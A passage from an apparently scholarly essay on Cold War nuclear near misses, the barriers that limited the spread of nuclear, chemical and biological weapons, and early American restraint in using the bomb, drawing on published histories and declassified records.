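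Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, gives the usual account in Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019). One bomb came down by parachute with little damage. The other broke apart on impact after its parachute malfunctioned, and Krepon writes that five of its six safety devices had failed. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at the Sandia laboratory, gave a different account in a 1969 review that the American government released in 2013. He concluded that the bomb with the working parachute had come closer to exploding, and that three of its four safety devices had failed to protect it.

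As the aircraft broke apart, it tore the bomb loose much as a crew would have released it over a target. Pins came out, the parachute opened, and the arming mechanism completed most of its steps. The bomb produced a firing signal when it hit the ground, but a low-voltage switch stopped the signal because the crew, who controlled the switch from inside the aircraft, still had it set to "safe".

A safeguard therefore worked as designed and prevented the explosion. But it was a matter of chance whether loose wires touched as the bomber broke up, and Jones thought such a short circuit could plausibly have closed the switch.

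The accident also shows why counting safety devices can mislead. Suppose each of four devices fails in one accident out of a hundred. If they fail independently, all four will fail together in one accident out of a hundred million. At Goldsboro, the bomber's break-up overcame several devices at once. If every accident did this, the risk would be close to one in a hundred, the chance of the last switch failing.

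American officials had set targets for this kind of risk. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, describes a 1955 army report that accepted a one in 100,000 chance per year of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States, and a one in 125 chance for an atomic bomb. If the second figure was also yearly, it implied about an 8 percent chance per decade. In the 1970s Sandia's engineers developed safety devices meant to disable a bomb in a crash or fire before anything could arm it, but older weapons without them stayed in service for years. High reliability theorists could cite the new devices in support of their view, while Sagan could cite the delay in replacing or refitting the older weapons.

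### The submarine B-59, 27 October 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of their brigade, was aboard one of them, B-59. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a 1997 talk republished by the Center for International Maritime Security, he described temperatures of 50 degrees Celsius in the compartments and over 60 near the diesel engines. Carbon dioxide was several times the permitted level, drinking water was short, and men were fainting. For days American ships had dropped explosive charges as signals to surface. The crews could hardly reach Moscow and followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio.

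In the best-known version of what happened next, which Krepon tells, three officers voted on whether to fire and only Arkhipov refused. Testimony from before and after Krepon's account does not support this version. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, gave his account to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi for *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). He recalled Captain Valentin Savitsky shouting that they would blast the Americans and die without disgracing the navy. According to Orlov, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

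The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington that gets secret documents released, assembled another version from veterans' accounts. In this version, B-59 had already surfaced because its batteries were empty. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, dazzled the men on the conning tower with searchlights and fired cannon alongside the submarine. Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo to be made ready, but he could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

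Arkhipov left out his own part and mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline. He did say that a commander might have dived instinctively after the first burst of cannon fire, and that once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at it. He said the searchlights prevented such a dive by leaving the captain unable to give any order.

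Communications failed on B-59, as did the American attempt to signal without seeming to attack. Arkhipov's judgement was the main reason the incident stopped, though chance helped. The blocked stairway caused a useful delay, and Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on this submarine rather than one of the other three. The standing orders he quoted let a commander use conventional weapons if he came under armed attack, and left him to decide whether cannon fire counted. Svetlana Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that Soviet commanders might have considered using nuclear torpedoes on more than one occasion. The Americans provoking them did not know about this threat.

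### The NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979

Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks from the air and from space, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The alarm lasted six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

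NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated attack somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. The failure was harder to prevent than a misloaded tape because, as the commander of NORAD later admitted, his staff could not reproduce it.

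The safeguard worked as designed in this case. The satellites and radars that detect launches were separate from the faulty display, and officers compared the display with them before doing anything irreversible. Chance mattered less than it did at Goldsboro. But Sagan thought the same alarm could have been far more dangerous if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles that morning, or if the two countries had been in a crisis. The military had also had a warning. On 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because a test tape was simulating a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. Simulated missiles could still enter the warning system seventeen years later.

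Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the 1979 false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". State Department adviser Marshal Shulman warned that such alerts were not rare and that people handled them with disturbing complacency. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a memorandum to Carter's national security adviser, Odom (1979) suggested that the president see the defense secretary's full explanation "if only for the record". In June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip apparently caused two more false alerts, and bomber crews started their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect further malfunctions but trusted "human safeguards" to catch them. The analyst Bruce Blair thought those safeguards were weakening, because plans to launch missiles while under attack left less time to confirm that an attack was real.

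Brezhnev's message arrived through his ambassador five days after the alarm, although the two governments had a direct link for emergencies. They had set up this hotline in 1963, after some messages during the Cuban crisis took hours to get through, and leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. It was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Lewis and colleagues think the hotline's popular image gives the illusion that leaders can always communicate in a crisis. A typed message that needs translating is much less useful in a six-minute alarm than in a confrontation lasting days.

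### Petrov's alarm, 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Soon after midnight the system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Relations were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

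Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Krepon writes that Petrov chose not to notify his superiors, but in his own later accounts Petrov said he telephoned them and reported a malfunction. He also said he had thought there was about an even chance that the alarm was real. Investigators traced the fault to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket exhaust.

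The warning system failed, and Petrov decided not to report the alarm to his superiors as a real attack. He had trained as an engineer, and he believed that a colleague with a purely military background might have passed it on, in which case the response depended partly on who was on duty. But a different officer would not have started a war alone. Ground radars would have had to confirm the missiles a few minutes later, and they would have detected none. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that a satellite warning by itself would not have been enough for a launch. Nobody outside Russia can be certain how the General Staff would have reacted that night.

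### The Chatham House cases and the illusion of control

Lewis and colleagues gathered thirteen cases from declassified documents, testimony and interviews, cross-checking where they could. They included incidents in which people considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They left out weapons accidents such as Goldsboro, as well as the 1961 Berlin crisis, which they thought deliberate manoeuvring had driven. Of the ten Cold War cases, four date from October and November 1962 and two from autumn 1983, which suggests that incidents cluster when governments already expect the worst.

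*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report on cases of near nuclear use, defines risk as probability multiplied by consequence but does not calculate the probability. It concludes only that the probability is above zero and higher than most people had assumed. It also warns that there may be many more cases than it found, since governments have reasons to hide mistakes, and that open countries can look more accident-prone than secretive ones.

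These cautions are sensible, but the list also includes only incidents that looked dangerous, and nobody knows how many other alarms officers dismissed within seconds. It therefore shows that near misses happened, but not how often an alarm turned into one. Not all thirteen incidents involved malfunctioning equipment, since five have escalating conflict listed among their causes.

The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has tried to explain why experts overestimate how controllable nuclear weapons are. *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) reviews what scholars have written about the Cuban missile crisis since the Cold War. Many of them mention luck but then draw lessons in crisis management, as if someone had controlled the outcome. Experts overestimate control partly because they depend on what governments release. An official in 1970 could sincerely believe that the crisis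 had been well managed because he had never heard of the nuclear torpedo aboard the Soviet submarine B-59.

Pelopidas also questions the idea that nuclear danger makes leaders careful by frightening them. He found that French leaders showed little fear in October 1962, even though a war would have reached France, so fear is unlikely to have taught them caution. His argument makes it harder to treat the long absence of nuclear war as proof of skill, but showing that skill was missing in a particular crisis would require evidence about that crisis.

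### What the sceptics say

In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais counted 37 episodes that writers had called dangerous, including 25 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He thought very few had come near to nuclear use, and he credits prudent leaders and effective controls. On this view, if a second set of sensors shows that an alarm is false, the controls have worked. Gavin, the historian who found several crises more dangerous than people had thought, is also wary of alarming stories. He stresses that most incidents would have led to war only if many separate things had gone wrong.

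The sceptics are right that writers have inflated some of these stories. The vote on B-59 probably never took place. Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski is said to have received a call about the NORAD alarm of November 1979 at three in the morning, then sat alone, believing everyone would be dead within half an hour. But that alarm came in the late morning, Washington time, and Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) places the call in June 1980.

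Correcting the stories does not always make them less frightening. There were fewer safety devices at Goldsboro than in the legend. Without the vote, there was no formal check on B-59's captain, and the story is left with a frightened man and a blocked stairway. Tertrais's approach works best for the NORAD alarm, where independent safeguards existed and worked, and worst where a single cause could defeat several safeguards, as the bomber's break-up did at Goldsboro.

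### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. They held such exercises regularly, but the National Security Archive (2013) found at least four new components in that year's version, including a rehearsal of new release procedures. The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

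American intelligence officers concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House, disagreed. Its secret report, which the government released in 2015, found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without realizing it. The board singled out Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, who noticed the Soviet alert but did not recommend a matching American one. A matching alert might have alarmed Moscow further. The board thought Perroots had made the right decision by instinct, without the information he needed.

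Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, rejects the board's conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He used the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, whose officers had followed the exercise and knew what it was, and found no sign of panic among them or their Soviet colleagues. The KGB's project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, which writers often cite as proof of Soviet fear, was still being set up in 1983. Miles regards the alerts as ordinary precautions.

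The board had secret intelligence on what Soviet forces did, but had to infer what Soviet leaders were thinking. Miles had documents from inside the alliance, but few from the small group around the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill in hospital. On present evidence, Miles has the better case about that week, because leaders who expected an attack would probably have warned the allied armies that would have to fight. Moscow could still have had a more general fear of attack, and a local commander could have taken the exercise more seriously than his superiors did. If Miles is right, Able Archer does not belong on the Chatham House list.

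### Counting the failures that did not happen

The sceptics and their opponents could settle more of their argument by asking of every incident how many more things would have had to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

| Incident | For a nuclear explosion | For a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro | The last switch had to close | American leaders also had to mistake the explosion for an attack |
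| B-59 | The order had to reach the torpedo officer, he had to obey, and the torpedo had to work | Washington also had to answer with nuclear weapons, and the exchange had to spread |
| NORAD, 1979 | The other sensors had to fail or officers had to ignore them, and the president had to order a launch | The same, since a launch would itself have begun a war |
| Petrov | An officer had to report the alarm as genuine, the General Staff had to accept it without radar, and Andropov had to order a launch | The same, since a launch would itself have begun a war |

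By this count Goldsboro came closest to an explosion, but an explosion there would probably not have killed a million people by itself, because the bomb fell in farmland. B-59 was further from an explosion than Goldsboro but closer to starting a war. The two false alarms were several steps from either. The usefulness of such a count also depends on whether the steps were independent. If three independent barriers each hold nine times out of ten, all three fail together once in a thousand times. If a crisis makes people so tense that each barrier holds only half the time, all three fail once in eight. The outcome of a false alarm on a quiet morning in 1979 is therefore poor evidence of what the same alarm would have caused in October 1962.

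Russia holds most of the records historians would need to judge how firm the remaining barriers were. It has still not released the documents on the submarines' mission to Cuba. Historians would learn from the General Staff's log for the night of Petrov's alarm whether anyone above him took the warning seriously. They could settle the dispute over Able Archer with records of Andropov's conversations in November 1983.

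Outsiders know even less about China. Lewis and colleagues include no Chinese case, but warn that the omission does not mean China's record was safer. In October 1969, when China's leaders feared a Soviet attack, the defence minister Lin Biao ordered the armed forces onto alert, including the small missile force. Historians still disagree about whether Mao had approved the order. They also do not know what would have stopped a missile crew from firing if the order had been misunderstood.

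## Whether secrets or materials limited the spread of the weapons

By 1991, forty-six years after Hiroshima, at most nine countries had built a nuclear weapon. If secrecy was the reason so few had, able physicists without access to classified papers should have been unable to design one. If the reason was that bombs were hard to make, as Bostrom's "easy nukes" argument assumes, a country could have had a complete design and still been unable to build a bomb for lack of fissile material. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory began testing whether outsiders could produce a design.

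### The Nth Country Experiment

The Livermore laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only published material. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to speak of an unknown "Nth country" that might come next. The physicists were to act as that country's scientists and design a bomb that, in small numbers, would give a small nation real influence in foreign affairs.

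The National Security Archive has published the surviving papers, but government censors removed nearly all the technical content. The physicists could get ordinary computing help, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, in case a member's expression gave something away. They needed security clearances because any design they produced would be restricted data.

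The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It took almost three years, though only about three person-years of labour. The physicists had chosen the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden then spent months giving secret briefings before anyone told them whether the design would have worked. According to Dobson, the weapons designer James Frank said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

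By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy could not stop good physicists from designing an atomic bomb. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors that the wartime designers had lacked. The result is therefore a poor guide to how effective secrecy was in 1945.

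They also did not build anything or have to obtain plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that a plutonium plant would cost around $60 million, and that running it would take $10 million a year and several hundred staff. Designing the bomb had taken three person-years, far less work than the plant would require each year.

### The Soviet intervals

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. It took less time to match the American hydrogen bomb, though how much less depends on what counts as one. In August 1953, nine months after the first American device, Soviet physicists tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion but was about 26 times weaker. They tested a true equivalent in November 1955, three years after the first American device and less than 21 months after the first usable American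 hydrogen bomb.

Espionage brought the first Soviet test forward, but nobody knows by how much. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Klaus Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Dean was guessing, since he could not see Soviet records. If he was right, the test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951. An American intelligence estimate of October 1946, quoted in *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, so it might well have been correct without Fuchs's help.

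Soviet leaders made little use of the stolen information before Hiroshima. According to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) account of the historian David Holloway's research, Stalin and his closest colleagues knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even when the first American test was near. Igor Kurchatov could not tell his physicists about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let them do the research themselves.

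After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the project everything it asked for, but it was still short of uranium. The first Soviet reactor started only in December 1946, and the reactor that made plutonium for the 1949 test started in June 1948. Until then, the Soviets had no material for a bomb, however good Fuchs's description of it was. By the time they began serious work on the hydrogen bomb, they had reactors, plutonium and a trained workforce, which probably explains much of why the gap between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs was shorter.

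### Tacit knowledge

A country with detailed plans for a bomb still found it very hard to copy, and a shortage of uranium does not explain why. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and personal contact and cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains that anyone can store and copy explicit knowledge, which consists of words, numbers and diagrams. A spy's photographs of a bomb's drawings would therefore not convey a machinist's feel for an unfamiliar metal.

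In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, Donald MacKenzie recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. An early plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Many of them worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

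Countries that tried to copy the American bomb had to solve many of the same problems again. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had to explain why he was asking for as many as 70 people, and he ended up needing many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. But they had not worked in every area there, so their practical knowledge had gaps, and the British bomb took five years, two more than the American one.

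The table gives MacKenzie's dates, some of which are estimates, with the intervals worked out from them.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic bomb or test | Years taken | First hydrogen test | Years from atomic to hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
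| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 11 | not known | |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | none by 1991 | |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | none | |

Every later country took longer to build an atomic bomb than the United States had, although each had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. But each also had to produce its own fissile material, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much of the time went into making the material and how much into making the bomb itself. MacKenzie concedes this and declines to estimate how long the design work takes. He also thinks hydrogen bombs depended less on tacit skill, since three of the four countries that followed the United States moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the Americans had.

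Livermore's early tests come closest to separating the need for tacit knowledge from the need for materials. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, it could draw on American stocks of fissile material and had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. Yet its first two bombs failed so badly in 1953 that one left its test tower standing, and it had no success until March 1955. These failures are weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than they seem, because Livermore was deliberately trying something new. Overseas programmes that began with more cautious designs all seem to have succeeded at their first test, which MacKenzie admits counts against his argument.

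Pakistan may be a better case. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by the historian Michael Dennis, repeats news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan plans for a proven bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. American officials said the Pakistanis still needed several years to master the design. If the reports are accurate, Pakistan had both the secret and the material but lacked the skill.

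Dennis concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. Skill can also become less of a barrier over time, as manufacturers build machines that do the skilled work. Copying DNA in a test tube once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy equipment that does it. In the 1980s Iraq tried to make up for its lack of skill by buying furnaces, presses and cameras from Western companies, but it was short of people who could use them well. By 1991 it had neither a finished design nor enough material for one bomb.

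Some of the testimony about tacit knowledge came from American weapons designers who opposed a ban on nuclear tests and had an interest in saying that experience was irreplaceable. MacKenzie answers that colleagues who favoured a ban agreed about the importance of experience. But most of these designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons that leave little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and say South Africa did so to some extent.

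No country is known to have obtained enough fissile material, tried hard to make a bomb from it and failed. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to explain some of the delay in building bombs, including why stolen plans saved the Soviet Union less time than one might expect, but it does not explain why so few countries ever had the bomb.

### Why large biological programmes achieved so little

Most of the microbes that interested weapons programmes occur in nature, and scientists have published a great deal about them. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists from the American and Soviet programmes and studied the records of several others. She found that such programmes were slow and costly and rarely produced what their governments had paid for. This suggests that even rich governments faced obstacles other than scarce materials and secret designs.

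She attributes this partly to the material. Living organisms respond to small differences in how people handle them, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. A programme does well if it keeps experienced teams together and lets them talk to each other, but secret programmes tend to divide the work into compartments and stop specialists from comparing notes. Secrecy therefore made Biopreparat less productive, even as it hid the programme from the West.

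Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, reached a similar conclusion in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and in earlier work on the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. Even with written instructions for a weapon that the Soviet military had already made, the plant's scientists needed several years, and help from people with experience at the military laboratories, to reproduce it.

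Although the programmes achieved little for the money, the American one had working weapons when Nixon ended it, and the Soviet one had plants ready for wartime production. Nobody used these weapons in a major war, so it is uncertain how well they would have worked. Much of the evidence comes from the recollections of former weapons scientists, who, like the bomb designers, may tend to think their own experience irreplaceable. But the Stepnogorsk case is hard to explain except by the importance of experience, because the plant had money, equipment, instructions and state support.

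### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had no state support, but it was richer and better educated than almost any terrorist group before it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. Aum had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organization, so Aum could work for years with little interference.

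From 1990 Aum tried to spread botulinum toxin and later anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died in these attacks, and the anthrax was a harmless strain. The sect's attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Aum had spent heavily on a factory meant to produce sarin by the ton, but the factory never worked properly. The sect also looked for uranium on a sheep station in Western Australia but never came close to building a bomb.

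Secrecy did little to stop Aum, which found much of the information it wanted in libraries and bought supplies through companies it controlled. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011) and found that the group had trouble turning what it read into working weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, tended to give important jobs to people he trusted, whatever their experience. The group then rushed its attack on the Tokyo subway because it feared a police raid.

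Aum killed 21 people, far fewer than the million deaths of a catastrophe. But it is only one group, and several of its mistakes were avoidable. Its chemists improved between 1993 and 1995, and a more patient sect, or one with a few experienced weapons scientists, might have killed many more. Its failure with biological weapons fits what Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel found in state programmes, which makes it more likely that skill was the obstacle there too.

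### Treaties, inspectors and exporters

Fissile material is the one ingredient of a nuclear weapon that is both indispensable and hard to hide in quantity, so governments built most of their controls around it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. In return they may have civilian nuclear technology.

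Boudreaux and colleagues, whose research Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The Baruch Plan had called for the Soviet Union to stop developing the bomb while it was behind. By 1968 it was ahead of nearly every other country and, like the United States, had more to lose if others got the bomb.

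Inspection under the treaty works much like an audit. A government tells the International Atomic Energy Agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. These measures, called safeguards, cannot physically prevent a government from taking material, but they can raise the chance that others find out before that government has a bomb.

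Such an audit is limited by how accurately the material can be measured. If a plant processes five tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, fifty kilograms, enough for several bombs, could go missing without anyone being sure of it. During the Cold War, inspectors also went almost exclusively to sites that governments had declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and passed its inspections for years while running a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site the inspectors regularly visited. They discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

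Export controls restrict sales of the equipment. In 1974 a group of supplier countries published a list of items they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards. That year India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to take special care when selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Pakistan got around these rules by buying many separate parts from European companies, helped by plans that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a Dutch enrichment project. The rules still made the route slower and more expensive, and pushed buyers towards equipment they would have to learn to use without help.

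### Countries that stopped

Counting only the countries that got the bomb leaves out those that probably could have. An essay on the Azerbaijani site Minval argues that the treaty and its inspectors often mattered less than superpower pressure, cost and domestic decisions. The histories of four countries support this to different degrees.

South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It arranged to buy a plant from France that could have extracted plutonium. Washington threatened to reconsider its whole relationship with Seoul, including military protection, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan started its programme after China's first nuclear test. The United States made it give up plutonium work in the 1970s, and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been spying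 for the CIA fled to America. Both governments depended on the United States for their defence and much of their trade, so American threats influenced them more than any treaty clause did. But the threats worked only because the two programmes still lacked plutonium. Controls on materials gave Washington time and something specific to forbid, and in Taiwan inspectors had helped raise the alarm.

Nobody had comparable power over Sweden. It was neutral and had its own uranium, skilled physicists and an advanced arms industry, and by the late 1950s many of its officers wanted nuclear weapons. The ruling Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organization campaigned against the bomb. The armed forces then began to see how much conventional equipment they would have to give up to pay for it. Cheap American reactor fuel, sold for peaceful use only, also made it harder to justify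 the expense of an independent plutonium supply. Sweden gave up the option because of cost and politics, although American fuel policy had made keeping it comparatively more expensive, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A determined Swedish government would not have been held back for long by secrecy or a lack of ability.

South Africa built six bombs despite an international arms embargo. It had its own uranium and an enrichment plant, and it stayed outside the treaty. MacKenzie notes that foreign cooperation on civilian nuclear power had helped train its engineers. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled after taking office in 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and both the Cold War and white rule were ending. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the bombs two years later. Years of sanctions had made good relations with the West more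 valuable, but no foreign government forced the decision, and most did not know for certain that the bombs existed.

India, Israel and Pakistan wanted the bomb more than they feared the penalties, and all three built it, though controls on materials delayed them. The controls seem to have been most effective where a government was undecided or vulnerable to pressure, because a slow and expensive programme gives opponents at home and allies abroad many chances to stop it.

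### Which barrier held for which weapon

Fissile material was the main barrier to the atomic bomb, certainly for terrorist groups and poor countries. Secrecy mattered most before August 1945, and after that it delayed the spread by a few years at best. Pressure and domestic choice probably did more than either to limit the spread among the dozen or more richer countries that could have paid for the material. Pakistani records from the 1980s could change this judgement. Lack of skill would seem a more important barrier if they confirm that Pakistan had enough Chinese uranium and a proven design in 1982 but could not produce a working weapon for several years. It would seem less important if the weapon was ready much sooner and the government kept quiet about it.

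A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb had to build an atomic bomb first, so it faced the same barrier. The Nth Country physicists also thought a hydrogen bomb would need tests, which other countries could usually detect. Secrecy may have slowed France, which took eight years to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, but China did it in three.

Nerve agents were much easier for states to make. Iraq produced them in quantity in the 1980s with chemicals and equipment from foreign companies. Western governments formed the Australia Group in 1985 to control such exports, but they were too late to stop Iraq. The difficulty of delivering enough poison to enough people limited the deaths more than secrecy or scarce materials did. Aum's failed factory suggests that large-scale production was also an obstacle for a private group, though another group's success would overturn that conclusion.

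Skill and organization mattered most for biological weapons, which need no scarce material comparable to plutonium. The importance of this barrier is also the least certain, because the evidence comes from a few programmes and the memories of people who worked in them. Russia still keeps most of the Soviet test results secret. If those results showed that new laboratories had routinely reproduced working weapons from written instructions, Stepnogorsk would look like an exception. A shortage of skill can also disappear without any government noticing, unlike a shortage of plutonium. This happened when laboratories began buying machines to copy DNA.

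## Why states held back when no equal retaliation threatened

Governments that overcame these obstacles still had to decide whether to use the weapons they had built. Fear of retaliation, a taboo and doubts about the weapons' military value all gave two nuclear powers reason to hold back, so the peace between the superpowers doesn't show which of these mattered. Wars against enemies who could not retaliate in kind are more informative. A government restrained only by fear would have used its worst weapons in those wars. One that respected a taboo would have refrained even if the weapons would have helped, and one that cared only about usefulness would have used them wherever they worked better than ordinary arms.

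The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, lists twelve occasions since 1945 on which leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. His threshold is low, since a request for a study during a crisis or an order to raise the alert level is enough. In at least eight of the twelve, the opponent had no nuclear weapons of its own.

### The American monopoly

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade the army to drop a third atomic bomb without his permission. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

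For the next four years no other country had the bomb. The hardest test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. According to Bennett, Defense Secretary James Forrestal recommended a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. Truman supplied the city by air instead. He also refused to hand the bombs over to the military. That July he told Forrestal and others that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women and children. But in September he told Forrestal he would use it if he had to.

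Truman had practical reasons for caution too. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and few aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

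The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a weaker test than it seems of whether states hold back when they don't face equal retaliation. The Soviet Union could not bomb Chicago, but it could have responded to a nuclear attack by occupying Paris. The taboo against using nuclear weapons had hardly begun to form. Truman's horror of them seems to have been personal, and in those four years he never had to choose between using them and accepting a serious defeat.

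### Korea

By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs, and Chinese troops were driving its army down the Korean peninsula. China and North Korea had no bombs, and their Soviet ally had only a handful. At a press conference on 30 November, Truman said use of the bomb had always been under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was so alarmed that he flew to Washington.

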